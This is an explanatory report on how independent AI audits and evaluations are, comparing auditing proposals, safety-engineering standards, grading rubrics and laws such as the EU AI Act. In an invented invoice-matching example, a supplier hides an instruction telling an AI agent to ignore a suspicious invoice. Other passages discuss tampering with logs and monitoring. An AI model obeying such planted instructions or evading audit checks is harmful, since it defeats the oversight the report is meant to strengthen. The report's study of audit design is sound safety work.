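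The analogy with accountancy is imperfect. IESBA lists professional monitoring and discipline among the things that can lower a threat, and an accountant who breaks the rules risks disciplinary action. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to have an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Without one, an outside AI auditor risks less by being lenient than an accountant does.

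### The rules in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor must come from outside the company. They consider internal audit departments not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own, even when those departments have some freedom from the product teams and the company calls them independent.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) set a looser threshold in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They define a third party as somebody outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Larkfield's legal department could qualify under that definition, although Kim and colleagues chose third-party assurance to reduce conflicts of interest.

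Brundage and colleagues add that the lead auditors on an outside team should own no direct equity in the company they audit, and should disclose any indirect holdings, such as those through an index fund. They would let other team members own equity if it is disclosed, because many experts in the field hold shares in AI developers and excluding them all could leave too few people to do the work.

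An auditing firm should also avoid depending on any single client for a material share of its revenue. Other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that earned equal fees from all its clients would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and eleven to stay under 10%. There are few frontier developers, so the paper suggests AI auditing might need a higher limit, though a firm could also spread its revenue by taking on other kinds of work.

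People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. If a long period would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left a developer could work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. The paper acknowledges that the lead auditor might then be only a front for the subcontractor, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

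Under the remaining rules, auditors' affiliations and financial stakes would go on a public register, the terms of each audit would follow a standard form, and payment would never depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues would prefer to go further and end auditors' direct financial dependence on the companies they audit, and they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

The paper has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, an auditor needs more evidence and these rules are stricter. The costs are rough estimates.

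| Level | Evidence | What an auditor could still miss | Independence rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks of tests through an API, some internal documents, and the company's own statements | Differences between the documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of direct evidence, including interviews and reruns of some of the company's tests | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, varied sources of revenue, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
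| AAL-3 | Years of full access to the models, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Money must come from somebody other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks with hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several separately chosen audit teams; probably some government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

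AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the paper lists selective use of favourable results as something an audit can detect. An AAL-1 audit of Larkfield might therefore miss the problem that makes people want an outside auditor, even if the audit firm had no ties to Larkfield. By AAL-4 the auditors need attestation and secure logs, so the most demanding version of institutional independence also requires process independence.

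An outside auditor also needs the freedom to make the choices that Larkfield's staff made in the example. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should define the measurements and success criteria themselves, and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The company would have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections would go into the final record where appropriate. That seems a sensible protection, since an outsider can make mistakes too, or may get more attention for an alarming result than a dull one.

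### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

In 2026 several frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. More than 100 people then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such assessments credible. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five minimum conditions:

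1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and offer no payment or reward that depends on the findings.
2. Each company embeds several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
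3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without going through anyone else. The company has a limited time to redact their reports, and may do so only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. The company does not retaliate, in court or otherwise, when evaluators choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. The evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
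5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

Larkfield's evaluator service would fail the first condition, as would a subsidiary of Larkfield or a consultancy that sells it other services on a large scale. But Larkfield could still choose its own evaluator and pay it a fixed fee, and the letter does not specify who should provide the secure funding in the fourth condition.

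Some signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, such as Transluce and METR, which might gain business if companies accepted the conditions. Readers should allow for that interest, although Larkfield has a much larger interest in the result of its own test.

The signatories offer an existing standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. METR, a non-profit whose staff contributed to AEF-1, describes it in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They say it also forbids payment that depends on results and includes the principle that evaluators should have freedom over their methods. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says its own principles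 for assessing models expand on AEF-1.

Disclosure of this kind is useful but limited. A reader who learns that an evaluator gets 60% of its income from Larkfield can give the report less weight, but the evaluator still depends on that income.

### Private firms, non-profits or public bodies

People who agree that the auditor should come from outside the company still disagree about which outsiders should do the work. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aircraft certification and the audit of public companies' accounts, and compared four types of auditor.

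Public bodies answer to the public and can have legal powers and security clearances, but their resources are inflexible, and they tend to build skills only when the public cares about the risk. An auditor chosen by the company it audits can draw on a flexible market of specialists, but has a reason to be lenient if it wants the company to choose it again. If a public body appoints the auditor instead, the auditor has a reason to do good work, though public tendering is slow. Internal auditors have the best access and know the product, but they serve private interests. Stein and colleagues call these descriptions idealised, and note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of their own, such as also selling consulting.

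In the nine systems, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies and the companies' internal auditors collect the evidence, and the public bodies judge it. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially "white-box" tests, which give the auditor access to the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" tests, which give partial access. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits and "black-box" tests, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers.

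The study supports this recommendation only indirectly, because it describes who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure how well each arrangement works. The recommendation rests on the assumption that auditing works best when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks. The study also says it is unclear how critical advanced AI will be.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a mostly private system under public oversight. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with AI development. They also think it safer to spread oversight power across several institutions than to concentrate it in one. But they expect AAL-4 audits to need some government involvement, for enforcement, legitimacy and access to national security information. Both proposals would let private firms do routine tests under public supervision, so they differ mainly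 on deep tests of a model's internals. Stein and colleagues' approach has an advantage for those tests if governments can recruit the necessary experts, because a public body does not need the developer's repeat business. Without those experts, a public audit might be independent but of poor quality.

The non-profit METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it access and tokens (credit for using their models). A non-profit that refuses fees may therefore still worry about losing access if it writes a harsh report. By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment for their work. Unpaid work may be easier to trust, but it limits the field to organisations that can find money elsewhere.

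*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

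The warning is serious for supporters of outside auditors, because their main argument was that companies choose a convenient scope, and a law can do the same. If a regulator asked only for Larkfield's overall refusal rate, an outside firm could confirm the 97% and have no reason to mention the power stations. Institutional independence helps with this problem only if the auditor can also decide what to examine.

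### Do outsiders know enough?

A developer's staff built the model, monitored it through months of training, and may already know where it fails. An outside auditor with API access for a few weeks may spend much of that time learning what the staff could have explained in an afternoon.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, takes a similar position. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and third parties complement that work "where appropriate". The Forum accepts that outsiders can add expertise, methodological independence and confidence in a company's claims, but this wording gives the company considerable discretion over when to invite them.

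These are good reasons to keep internal teams, and Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing should complement those teams' work rather than replace it. But they are weaker reasons to give those teams the final word. A developer can share its records and explain its model to an outsider, which is the purpose of the access condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, but its own staff have an interest in the result however expert they are. An auditor that works with several companies can also compare their safeguards and recognise a problem it has seen elsewhere, which a single developer's staff cannot do.

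A shortage of staff is a harder problem. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, though they describe the estimate as a first approximation. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of these people work for developers or own shares in them. Strict rules on shares and cooling-off periods would make the shortage worse, which explains why Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions. They also suggest that a lead auditor assemble a team from several organisations, such as an accounting firm to examine governance and a specialist laboratory to test the model. That would help the team cover the range of skills needed but would not create more specialists.

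Security is another difficulty. Somebody could copy the weights, and developers may also worry that an auditor who works for several of them will pass one company's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries already show sensitive files to outsiders. In a merger, for instance, a "clean team" can examine confidential records, but its members take no part in decisions where the information would give them a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices that the developer issues.

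Technical tools could also help. The non-profit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, has tested a system that uses secure enclaves to protect both the model and the tests, but so far only on small models that were not in commercial use. Until such tools work on the largest models, outside auditors will be able to examine a model's internals only if the developer trusts their staff.

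## The case for grading both kinds of independence and reporting each

Larkfield can still choose easy questions when an audit uses an enclave, and an outside firm cannot count a test run that Larkfield left out of the logs. Supporters of grading therefore want audit reports to show who controlled the auditor and how well the evidence was protected, with a level for each, instead of a single word such as "independent".

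For example, a report might include the sentence "A firm that Larkfield chose and paid confirmed the figure of 97% from logs that Larkfield's administrators could have edited." This gives customers much more information than "independently verified", which a company could also use to describe that audit. An insurer might accept such an audit for a chatbot that suggests recipes and reject it for one that writes security software.

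Grading also lets a company that cannot afford the most thorough audit describe a modest one truthfully. With a yes-or-no label, a company that only just qualifies has no reason to improve, and one that falls short may be tempted to call its audit independent anyway. A graded report shows both companies what to fix.

### Levels of independence in safety engineering

Safety engineers have graded independence for decades. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking whether systems and software do what they should, distinguishes three kinds. Checkers have technical independence if they form their own view of the problem and did not help build the system. They have managerial independence if an organisation separate from the developers decides what they examine and how. They have financial independence if the developers do not control their budget. A firm hired by Larkfield might have the first two but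 lack financial independence, because Larkfield could cut its budget.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It ranks assessors by their distance from the developers. Depending on the risk, the assessor may have to be an independent person, department or organisation. That risk is judged partly by the target safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4 and expresses how reliably the system must work.

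Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that at lower SILs, a company may achieve enough independence internally by separating roles, having colleagues review each other's work and adding management controls. At higher SILs, the standard increasingly expects assessors to have separate management, and eventually to be independent of the development organisation altogether. An arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may therefore fail at SIL 3. Intertek sells outside assessments, so it benefits when companies read the standard strictly, but the standard itself sets the levels.

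The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the unpublished third edition, lists new requirements on levels of independence among the main changes. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers organisations that inspect things such as products, factories and industrial processes. The 2012 edition had three types of inspection body. Type A bodies had to be independent of the parties involved with what they inspected, while types B and C could belong to a company that made or used it. According to ISO (2026), the new edition, published in March 2026, replaces these with Type A and "Type non-A", which "reduces ambiguity and improves practical application". UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, gives inspection bodies three years to switch (*ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*).

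An in-house inspector still has to meet conditions. CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from a vehicle inspection association, notes that every inspection body must now be impartial, whatever its type. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, an inspection body may be part of a larger company but must be identifiable within it and have internal agreements for the work it does there. It must watch for threats to its impartiality and show how it deals with them, and inspectors' pay must not influence their results. NATA adds that one body can meet different independence requirements for different activities. A body's type therefore describes a particular inspection job, and an auditing firm could likewise be independent of one AI developer but not of another.

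These schemes have sensible reasons to accept internal assessors in some cases. If a failure would do little harm, an outside organisation may cost more than the extra protection is worth. Colleagues can catch many honest mistakes that they did not make themselves. Intertek says the stricter levels are meant to protect against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error, and that this protection needs to be stronger when more is at stake. A company may also want an inspection for its own use. For example, a factory that inspects its own boilers to decide when to replace them gains nothing from a misleading result.

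Neither reason excuses Larkfield from an outside audit. Its test is about break-ins, including some at power stations, and it publishes the result to persuade outsiders. But if Larkfield used the same evaluator service to decide which version of the model to develop further, an internal check could be enough.

ISO decided that three types were too many, while the next edition of IEC 61508 will cover levels in more detail. The ISO change is a warning for anyone designing grades for AI audits, because a scale is useful only if assessors can agree on where an audit belongs on it.

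### Three scales for AI audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander published their rubric in September 2026. They designed it for AI agents, which use tools and take actions with limited supervision. The rubric applies both to audits of agents and to audits that agents carry out, and it has three scales, each from 0 to 3.

Principal independence is about who controls the auditor. Substrate independence is about whether the auditor's AI and the audited AI share components, such as the model, the tools, the safety filters and the computers they run on. Two systems that share components may miss the same fault. Evidence independence is about who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

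| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The AI's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the AI cannot edit but its provider or operator can |
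| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company engages and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | No shared AI component, a separate route to the data, and a list of components that others can verify | Records from attested software, so that the provider cannot invent them beforehand |

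Even at grade 3, the evidence scale assumes that nobody has broken the trusted hardware.

To assign the grades, auditors record who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each side, and list the components each side uses. If either side withholds its list, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1. Otherwise, a company could improve its grade by hiding what it shares with its auditor. The evidence grade is that of the weakest record the conclusion relies on, so one editable log sets the grade even if all the other records are attested. An AI may collect and analyse evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

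The principal scale roughly measures institutional independence, and its top grade depends partly on who pays the auditor. Process independence has no scale of its own. Running the check as a separate process, with its own credentials, stops the tested AI from editing the record, which is enough for grade 1 on evidence. Grade 2 also requires an outside witness.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also suggest minimum grades that rise with risk, much as IEC 61508 does. A low-risk use would need at least 1 on every scale, and a high-risk use at least 2. A safety-critical use would need 3 for principal, 2 for substrate and 3 for evidence. They call these figures provisional and admit that auditors with a principal grade of 3 "barely exist".

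### Grading the four Larkfield audits

Applying the rubric to the four cases in the opening table requires a few assumptions. Suppose Larkfield scores the answers with another version of its own model, while the outside firm, which Larkfield pays, uses its own tools and a rival vendor's model. A second team at Larkfield, under the same manager as the model's developers, runs the evaluator service. The tested model cannot edit any of the logs. When the outside firm runs its own tests, it enters the signed results in a log with an outside witness.

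Each cell gives the grades for principal, substrate and evidence, in that order.

| | Larkfield conducts the check | A separate organisation conducts the check |
|---|---|---|
| **No separate process** | 0, 1, 1 (lowest: 0) | 2, 2, 1 (lowest: 1) |
| **Separate process with its own key** | 1, 1, 1 (lowest: 1) | 2, 2, 2 (lowest: 2) |

The evaluator service's signing key does not raise its evidence grade, because Larkfield's staff control the key. The service scores higher than the engineers' own tests only because a second team runs it. If Larkfield moved the service into an enclave and found an outside witness, the evidence grade could rise to 3, but the lowest grade would still be 1.

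The service also ties with the outside firm that works only from logs if we compare only their lowest grades, since both have a 1. Most customers would trust the firm more, and the full set of grades supports that judgment. The firm's grades of 2, 2, 1 are higher than the service's 1, 1, 1 on two scales and equal on the third.

Some arrangements are hard to grade. An internal audit department that reports to the board is further from the developers than a team that shares their manager, but it is not a separate organisation, so it falls between grades 1 and 2. The evidence grades also do not quite fit an outside firm that keeps signed records on its own machines without a witness. Larkfield could not easily edit those records, but the firm could, so two honest assessors might grade the evidence differently.

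None of the scales measures whether the auditor asked good questions. An audit graded 3 on every scale could still mix easy requests with dangerous ones and report a reassuring 97%. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a high grade on a badly designed audit shows only that its irrelevant findings are well attested. The scales also don't measure how much of the system the auditor could see, which they treat as a separate matter. An auditor with full access to a model's internals still gets a low evidence grade if the company could have altered the files.

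### Using the lowest grade as a summary

Ghanem and Al-Bander summarise an audit by its lowest grade because they assume that somebody may be trying to obtain a favourable opinion that the system does not deserve. That person needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor under the company's control can sign whatever opinion the company wants. An auditor's AI that shares the audited system's blind spots will miss what the system missed. Altered evidence can fool even an honest auditor with excellent tools. An audit would get 0 if the auditor ran the audited company's own model on the system's account of itself, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor.

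They illustrate the argument with an invented AI agent that matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags anything suspicious. In one arrangement, the company's internal audit team repeats the matching with a second agent that uses the same family of model and the same connecting software, and reads ordinary logs. The arrangement's grades are 1, 0, 1, so the summary is 0. A supplier could hide an instruction in a note telling the first agent to ignore a suspicious invoice, and the same note would tend to fool the second agent. If an operator rewrote the log afterwards, the audit team could not tell.

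In a stronger arrangement, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed set of rules, using attested records. This arrangement's grades are 2, 3 and 3. The fixed rules catch a duplicate invoice, and a rewritten log no longer matches its earlier digests. The hidden instruction might still fool both models, but this is less likely because they come from different vendors. Since the system is imagined, the example shows how the scales are supposed to work but does not test them on real faults.

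Using the lowest grade as the summary improves companies' incentives. A company might find it easier to buy better hardware than to give up control of its auditor. If the summary were an average, Larkfield could raise it by adding an enclave to its in-house service. Under the lowest-grade rule, the summary would not rise until Larkfield also dealt with its other weaknesses.

But the argument is less convincing when nobody is trying to cheat. An internal audit team may well catch an honest mistake that the agent's operators overlooked, even though the rubric gives both a summary of 0. The lowest grade is best read as a warning about what a determined cheat could exploit, since it is a poor estimate of how many ordinary mistakes an audit will find.

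A more basic problem is that the three scales may not be comparable. The rule treats a 2 for principal as equal to a 2 for evidence, but nobody has measured whether bribing or pressuring a paid auditor is as hard as defeating a witnessed log. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that the levels have not been calibrated against one another, and that splitting or merging levels on one scale can change the summary even when the audit has not changed.

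If internal audit departments had their own level on the principal scale, it would be level 2, and outside firms paid by the company would move up from 2 to 3. An audit graded 2, 3, 3 would become 3, 3, 3, and its summary grade would rise from 2 to 3, even though the firm, the client and the evidence were the same.

In a numerical model with assumed inputs, Ghanem and Al-Bander found that the lowest grade overstated the protection against cheating in 27% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 92% for a simple average. In the model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3, 3 also did better than an audit with 2, 2, 2, although only the second would meet their minimum for high-risk uses. They therefore want every report to include all three grades. They treat the minimum grades as provisional until someone has planted known faults in real systems and counted how many each kind of audit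 catches.

It is better to publish all three grades, even if somebody later calibrates the scales. A regulator's auditor who reads editable logs (3, 3, 1) and an internal team with attested records (1, 3, 3) both have a lowest grade of 1. But the auditor needs better records, while the internal team's company needs to let somebody else do the audit.

### A lower grade or a different kind of check

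Ku and Siddiqui proposed a stricter labelling rule in August 2026. They consider a check under common administrative control weaker "in kind", so it does not count as even a low grade of independence.

The difference matters for Larkfield's own evaluator service. Its grades of 1, 1, 1 meet Ghanem and Al-Bander's provisional minimum for low-risk uses, so Larkfield could say that it had passed an independence standard, and customers might conclude that the audit was slightly independent. Under Ku and Siddiqui's rule, the audit was not independent at all, although it might still be careful and useful. That label would change only if somebody outside Larkfield's control did the checking, even if Larkfield added an enclave, a better log and ten thousand more questions.

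The safety engineering standard IEC 61508 can allow an "independent person" to work for the same company as the developers. The rule would let Ku and Siddiqui accept that person's work, but the report would have to call it a check under common control.

They propose several checks before anyone uses the independent label:

- Find out which people or organisations actually produced the decision, assembled the evidence and verified it, and who controls each of them.
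- Compare the claim of separate control with other evidence, such as who employs the verifier, who governs the organisation and who has custody of the keys.
- Confirm that the verifier's signature really came from the verifier, and that neither the producer nor the person who assembled the evidence controls the signing key.
- If any of these checks fails, withhold the label and keep a record of the failure.

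Ku and Siddiqui provide a machine-readable format for the evidence, so a program can check whether the field for the verifier's administrative domain is filled in. Someone still has to look at the organisations themselves to establish whether the entry is true.

Ku and Siddiqui's rule also has a gap, because it puts all outside verifiers in one category. A firm that earns most of its income from Larkfield and an auditor appointed and paid by a regulator could both qualify, as long as Larkfield controls neither them nor their keys. Ku and Siddiqui ask for disclosure of other risks, such as incompetence or a shared cause of failure, but their checks on control do not rank verifiers by who pays them. They also have not tested whether readers understand the labels.

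The two proposals are fairly easy to combine. Grades 0 and 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's principal scale describe checks inside the audited organisation, and grades 2 and 3 describe checks by somebody else. A report could therefore begin with whether the audited company controlled the auditor, then list the three grades. Larkfield's service would be "a check under common control, with grades of 1, 1, 1", and better evidence would not remove the label "under common control". ISO/IEC 17020 already makes a similar division between Type A and all other types. Keeping the label separate also prevents a misleading pass, because a customer who requires an independent audit can reject Larkfield's service before looking at the grades.

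### Hillier's grades for his own company

Joel Hillier applied the rubric to the published records of his own company, Certisyn, the verification software provider whose incomplete readings of public addresses came up earlier. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that he gave the records a 2 for both principal and evidence.

The substrate grade was harder to settle. Certisyn's checking program consists of fixed, hand-written rules and contains no AI model, so it cannot share a model's blind spots with the systems it checks. But it may receive data by the same route as those systems, so a fault in that route could affect both. Ghanem and Al-Bander say the grade depends on whether Certisyn's readings are independent of that route, which Hillier would have to state.

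The exercise exposed a gap in the rubric, whose evidence scale shows who could have altered a record but not how much the record covers. Hillier proposed that each record state whether the reading finished, which set of items it came from, and what was left out and why. Ghanem and Al-Bander added this statement to their protocol but kept it separate from the evidence grade, because a record's completeness doesn't show whether it was properly attested or tampered with.

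The choice of check also matters. In his measurements, 294 of the 298 pages whose digests changed between readings still had the same number of bytes, so a program that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all of the changes.

Certisyn also published a test of its checking tool, with 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean samples, and an outsider can repeat some of the checks with a single command. These results are good evidence of how the tool performs on the faults tested, which did not include attacks on AI agents. They do not show who controls Certisyn or pays for its work.

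Hillier recognises the problem with his principal grade of 2. He was reviewing his own company when he assigned it, and a review of that kind gets a principal grade of 0 on the same rubric. The 2 may be correct, but he has an interest in the answer and holds much of the information that others would need to check it. Larkfield could just as easily print a 2 on its own report. Hillier's exercise is also not an outside test of the rubric, because Ghanem and Al-Bander revised their paper in response to it.

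Outsiders can check the evidence grade more easily than the principal grade, because they can examine the signatures and the log themselves. For the principal grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol calls for contracts, payment records and declarations of conflicts of interest. Certisyn's principal grade is self-reported until someone outside the company has examined those documents.

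## What laws, standards and voluntary accords require

A customer who wants to know who controls Larkfield's auditor would have to see contracts and payment records, which Larkfield has no reason to hand over. A law can force Larkfield to disclose them, or it can restrict who may be the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared their rubric with several sets of rules and concluded that the rules cover who controls the auditor, but not whether somebody could have altered the evidence undetected.

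The rules cover different subjects, and not all of them are binding. The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or border control. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard for the bodies that certify how companies manage AI, and the UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit (September 2026) helps public bodies manage the risks of their own AI projects. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The table compares these documents on four points.

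| Instrument | Who may do the audit | Who appoints and pays | Ties that rule an auditor out | Must records reveal tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, internal control** | The provider of the system | The provider | None, since the provider assesses itself | No |
| **EU AI Act, notified body** | An organisation that a national authority has approved | Usually the provider; a public authority does the job for some public uses | Dependence on the provider, its competitors or others with an economic interest; design work; consultancy | No |
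| **Digital Services Act, Article 37** | An independent organisation with proven expertise | The platform | Related non-audit work within 12 months before or after; over ten years of consecutive audits; fees that depend on the result | No, but auditors get access to data and premises |
| **New York City, Local Law 144** | Anyone capable of objective and impartial judgement | Usually the employer or the tool's vendor | A role in making or using the tool; a job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | No |
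| **ISO/IEC 42006:2025** | An impartial certification body | The company that wants the certificate | Conflicts of interest, including advice on the management system | No |
| **UK AI Risk Management Toolkit** | The project team; for some tests, people outside it | The public body | Membership of the project team, for those tests | No, only logging and preservation |
| **White House accord** | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The companies agreed in December to hire one | Not stated | Not stated |

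### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Before a provider (the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name) puts the system on the EU market, somebody must check that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the relevant rules, sets out who does this. It still shows the wording from before July 2026, when a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the article. That wording gives three routes:

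- **Biometric systems, such as facial recognition.** If the provider has fully applied the EU's recognised technical standards, it may check the system itself or bring in a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. If no such standards or official substitutes exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body.
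- **Other high-risk uses on the Act's own list, including hiring, education and critical infrastructure.** The provider checks the system itself.
- **Products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.** The provider follows the existing procedure for that product, which now includes the AI requirements.

The Act calls a provider's own check "internal control". The provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the procedure, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. If Larkfield sold a tool that sorts job applications, its own staff could do both checks. In New York City, an employer would need an independent bias audit before using such a tool.

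Ghanem and Al-Bander give internal control a 1 on their principal scale, which measures who controls the auditor, and give notified bodies the top grade of 3. The 3 looks generous because the rubric reserves it for auditors appointed and paid by somebody other than the audited company, whereas Article 43 lets the provider choose any notified body, and the provider pays the fee. A 2 seems closer, although a notified body also answers to the authority that approved it, which a privately hired firm may not. A 3 fits better for systems meant for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, because a public regulator called the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for these systems whenever the procedure requires one. The 1 for internal control is likewise justified only if a second team does the checking.

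The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though the body may use a system it has assessed if its own operations need it. They also may not sell consultancy that could conflict with their independence. The body must have enough in-house experts to judge any work it contracts out.

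These rules would stop a firm that designed Larkfield's safeguards from certifying them. They do not limit the share of its income that a notified body may earn from one client, although Brundage and colleagues would like such a limit. A body that earned 60% of its fees from Larkfield would have to meet only the general duty to safeguard its impartiality.

The Act is much less specific about records. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* shows that a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can spot risks, notice substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 is more detailed about remote biometric identification, for which the log must include the start and end of each use and the database searched. But as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the article does not require logs to be tamper-evident. If a Larkfield administrator deleted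 a hundred awkward entries, that might well breach other duties, but Article 12 would not require the log to reveal the deletion.

The Act also addresses unreliable evidence through testing. A notified body can demand further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also get access to the training data and, where other methods have failed, to the model. An auditor who can repeat a test does not need to trust the provider's record of it, but must still rely on the log for questions about the past, such as how often the tool rejected applicants over 50 last March.

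The EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but its requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, do not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, attributes a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the Act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, delays of 16 and 12 months. Until then, buyers who want assurance about these systems will have to rely largely on voluntary audits.

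### Online platforms and general-purpose models

Of the instruments in the table, Article 37 of the Digital Services Act has the most precise rules on ties between auditors and the companies they audit. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it such services for 12 months afterwards. The auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

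If Larkfield were subject to the Act, a firm that advised it on a safeguard in spring could not audit that safeguard in autumn. Larkfield would also have to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. But Article 37 does not require Larkfield to keep its own data in a form that would reveal changes made before the auditor arrived.

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the Act recommends that large developers have these models evaluated by third parties but does not require it. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) make a firmer commitment to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

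The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and fail to find one is realistic. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it set unattractive terms, and it would then do the assessment alone.

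### Hiring tools, certificates and public projects

New York City's hiring law has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Its rules bar auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a direct financial interest in either. An employer can still choose and pay the auditor.

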